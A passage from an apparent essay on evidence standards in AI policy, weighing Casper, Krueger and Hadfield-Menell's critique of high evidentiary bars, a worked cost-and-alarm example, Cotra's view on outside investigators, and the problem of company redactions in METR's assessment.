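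Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence systematically favours inaction. Evidence of familiar, easily measured harms arrives sooner than evidence of new ones, and the companies that would face regulation control much of the data. Tobacco companies spent decades asking for more research. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that generate evidence, such as requirements to register and document AI systems.

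The worked decision supports them on the effect of a high standard. The measure that costs 25 is worth adopting once the chance of early arrival exceeds 25%, and a single alarm raises that chance to 63%. A government that waits until the chance reaches 90% would need three independent alarms in a row. At one alarm a year, the third would come about a year after the milestone. About 37% of alarms would be false, though, so officials who acted on a single alarm would sometimes have to defend an expensive measure that proved unnecessary.

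No single standard of evidence suits every measure. A measure that costs 10 units is justified at a 10% chance, and reporting rules may cost even less. The two camps largely agree on these measures. They disagree mainly about expensive ones, such as blocking a training run, where a high standard protects companies from costly mistakes but gives everyone else less protection than a low standard would.

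Cotra thinks the debate about checking companies' safety claims is misdirected, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, and scientists could judge the quality of the investigators' work.

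Anthropic's redactions from METR's November assessment show how hard it will be to tie commitments to evidence. The best evidence that research is accelerating is likely to be commercially valuable for the same reason that it is alarming. A legislature that acts only on public proof would have to ignore anything companies redact, so a trigger based on such evidence needs a regulator with the right to read the redacted material.
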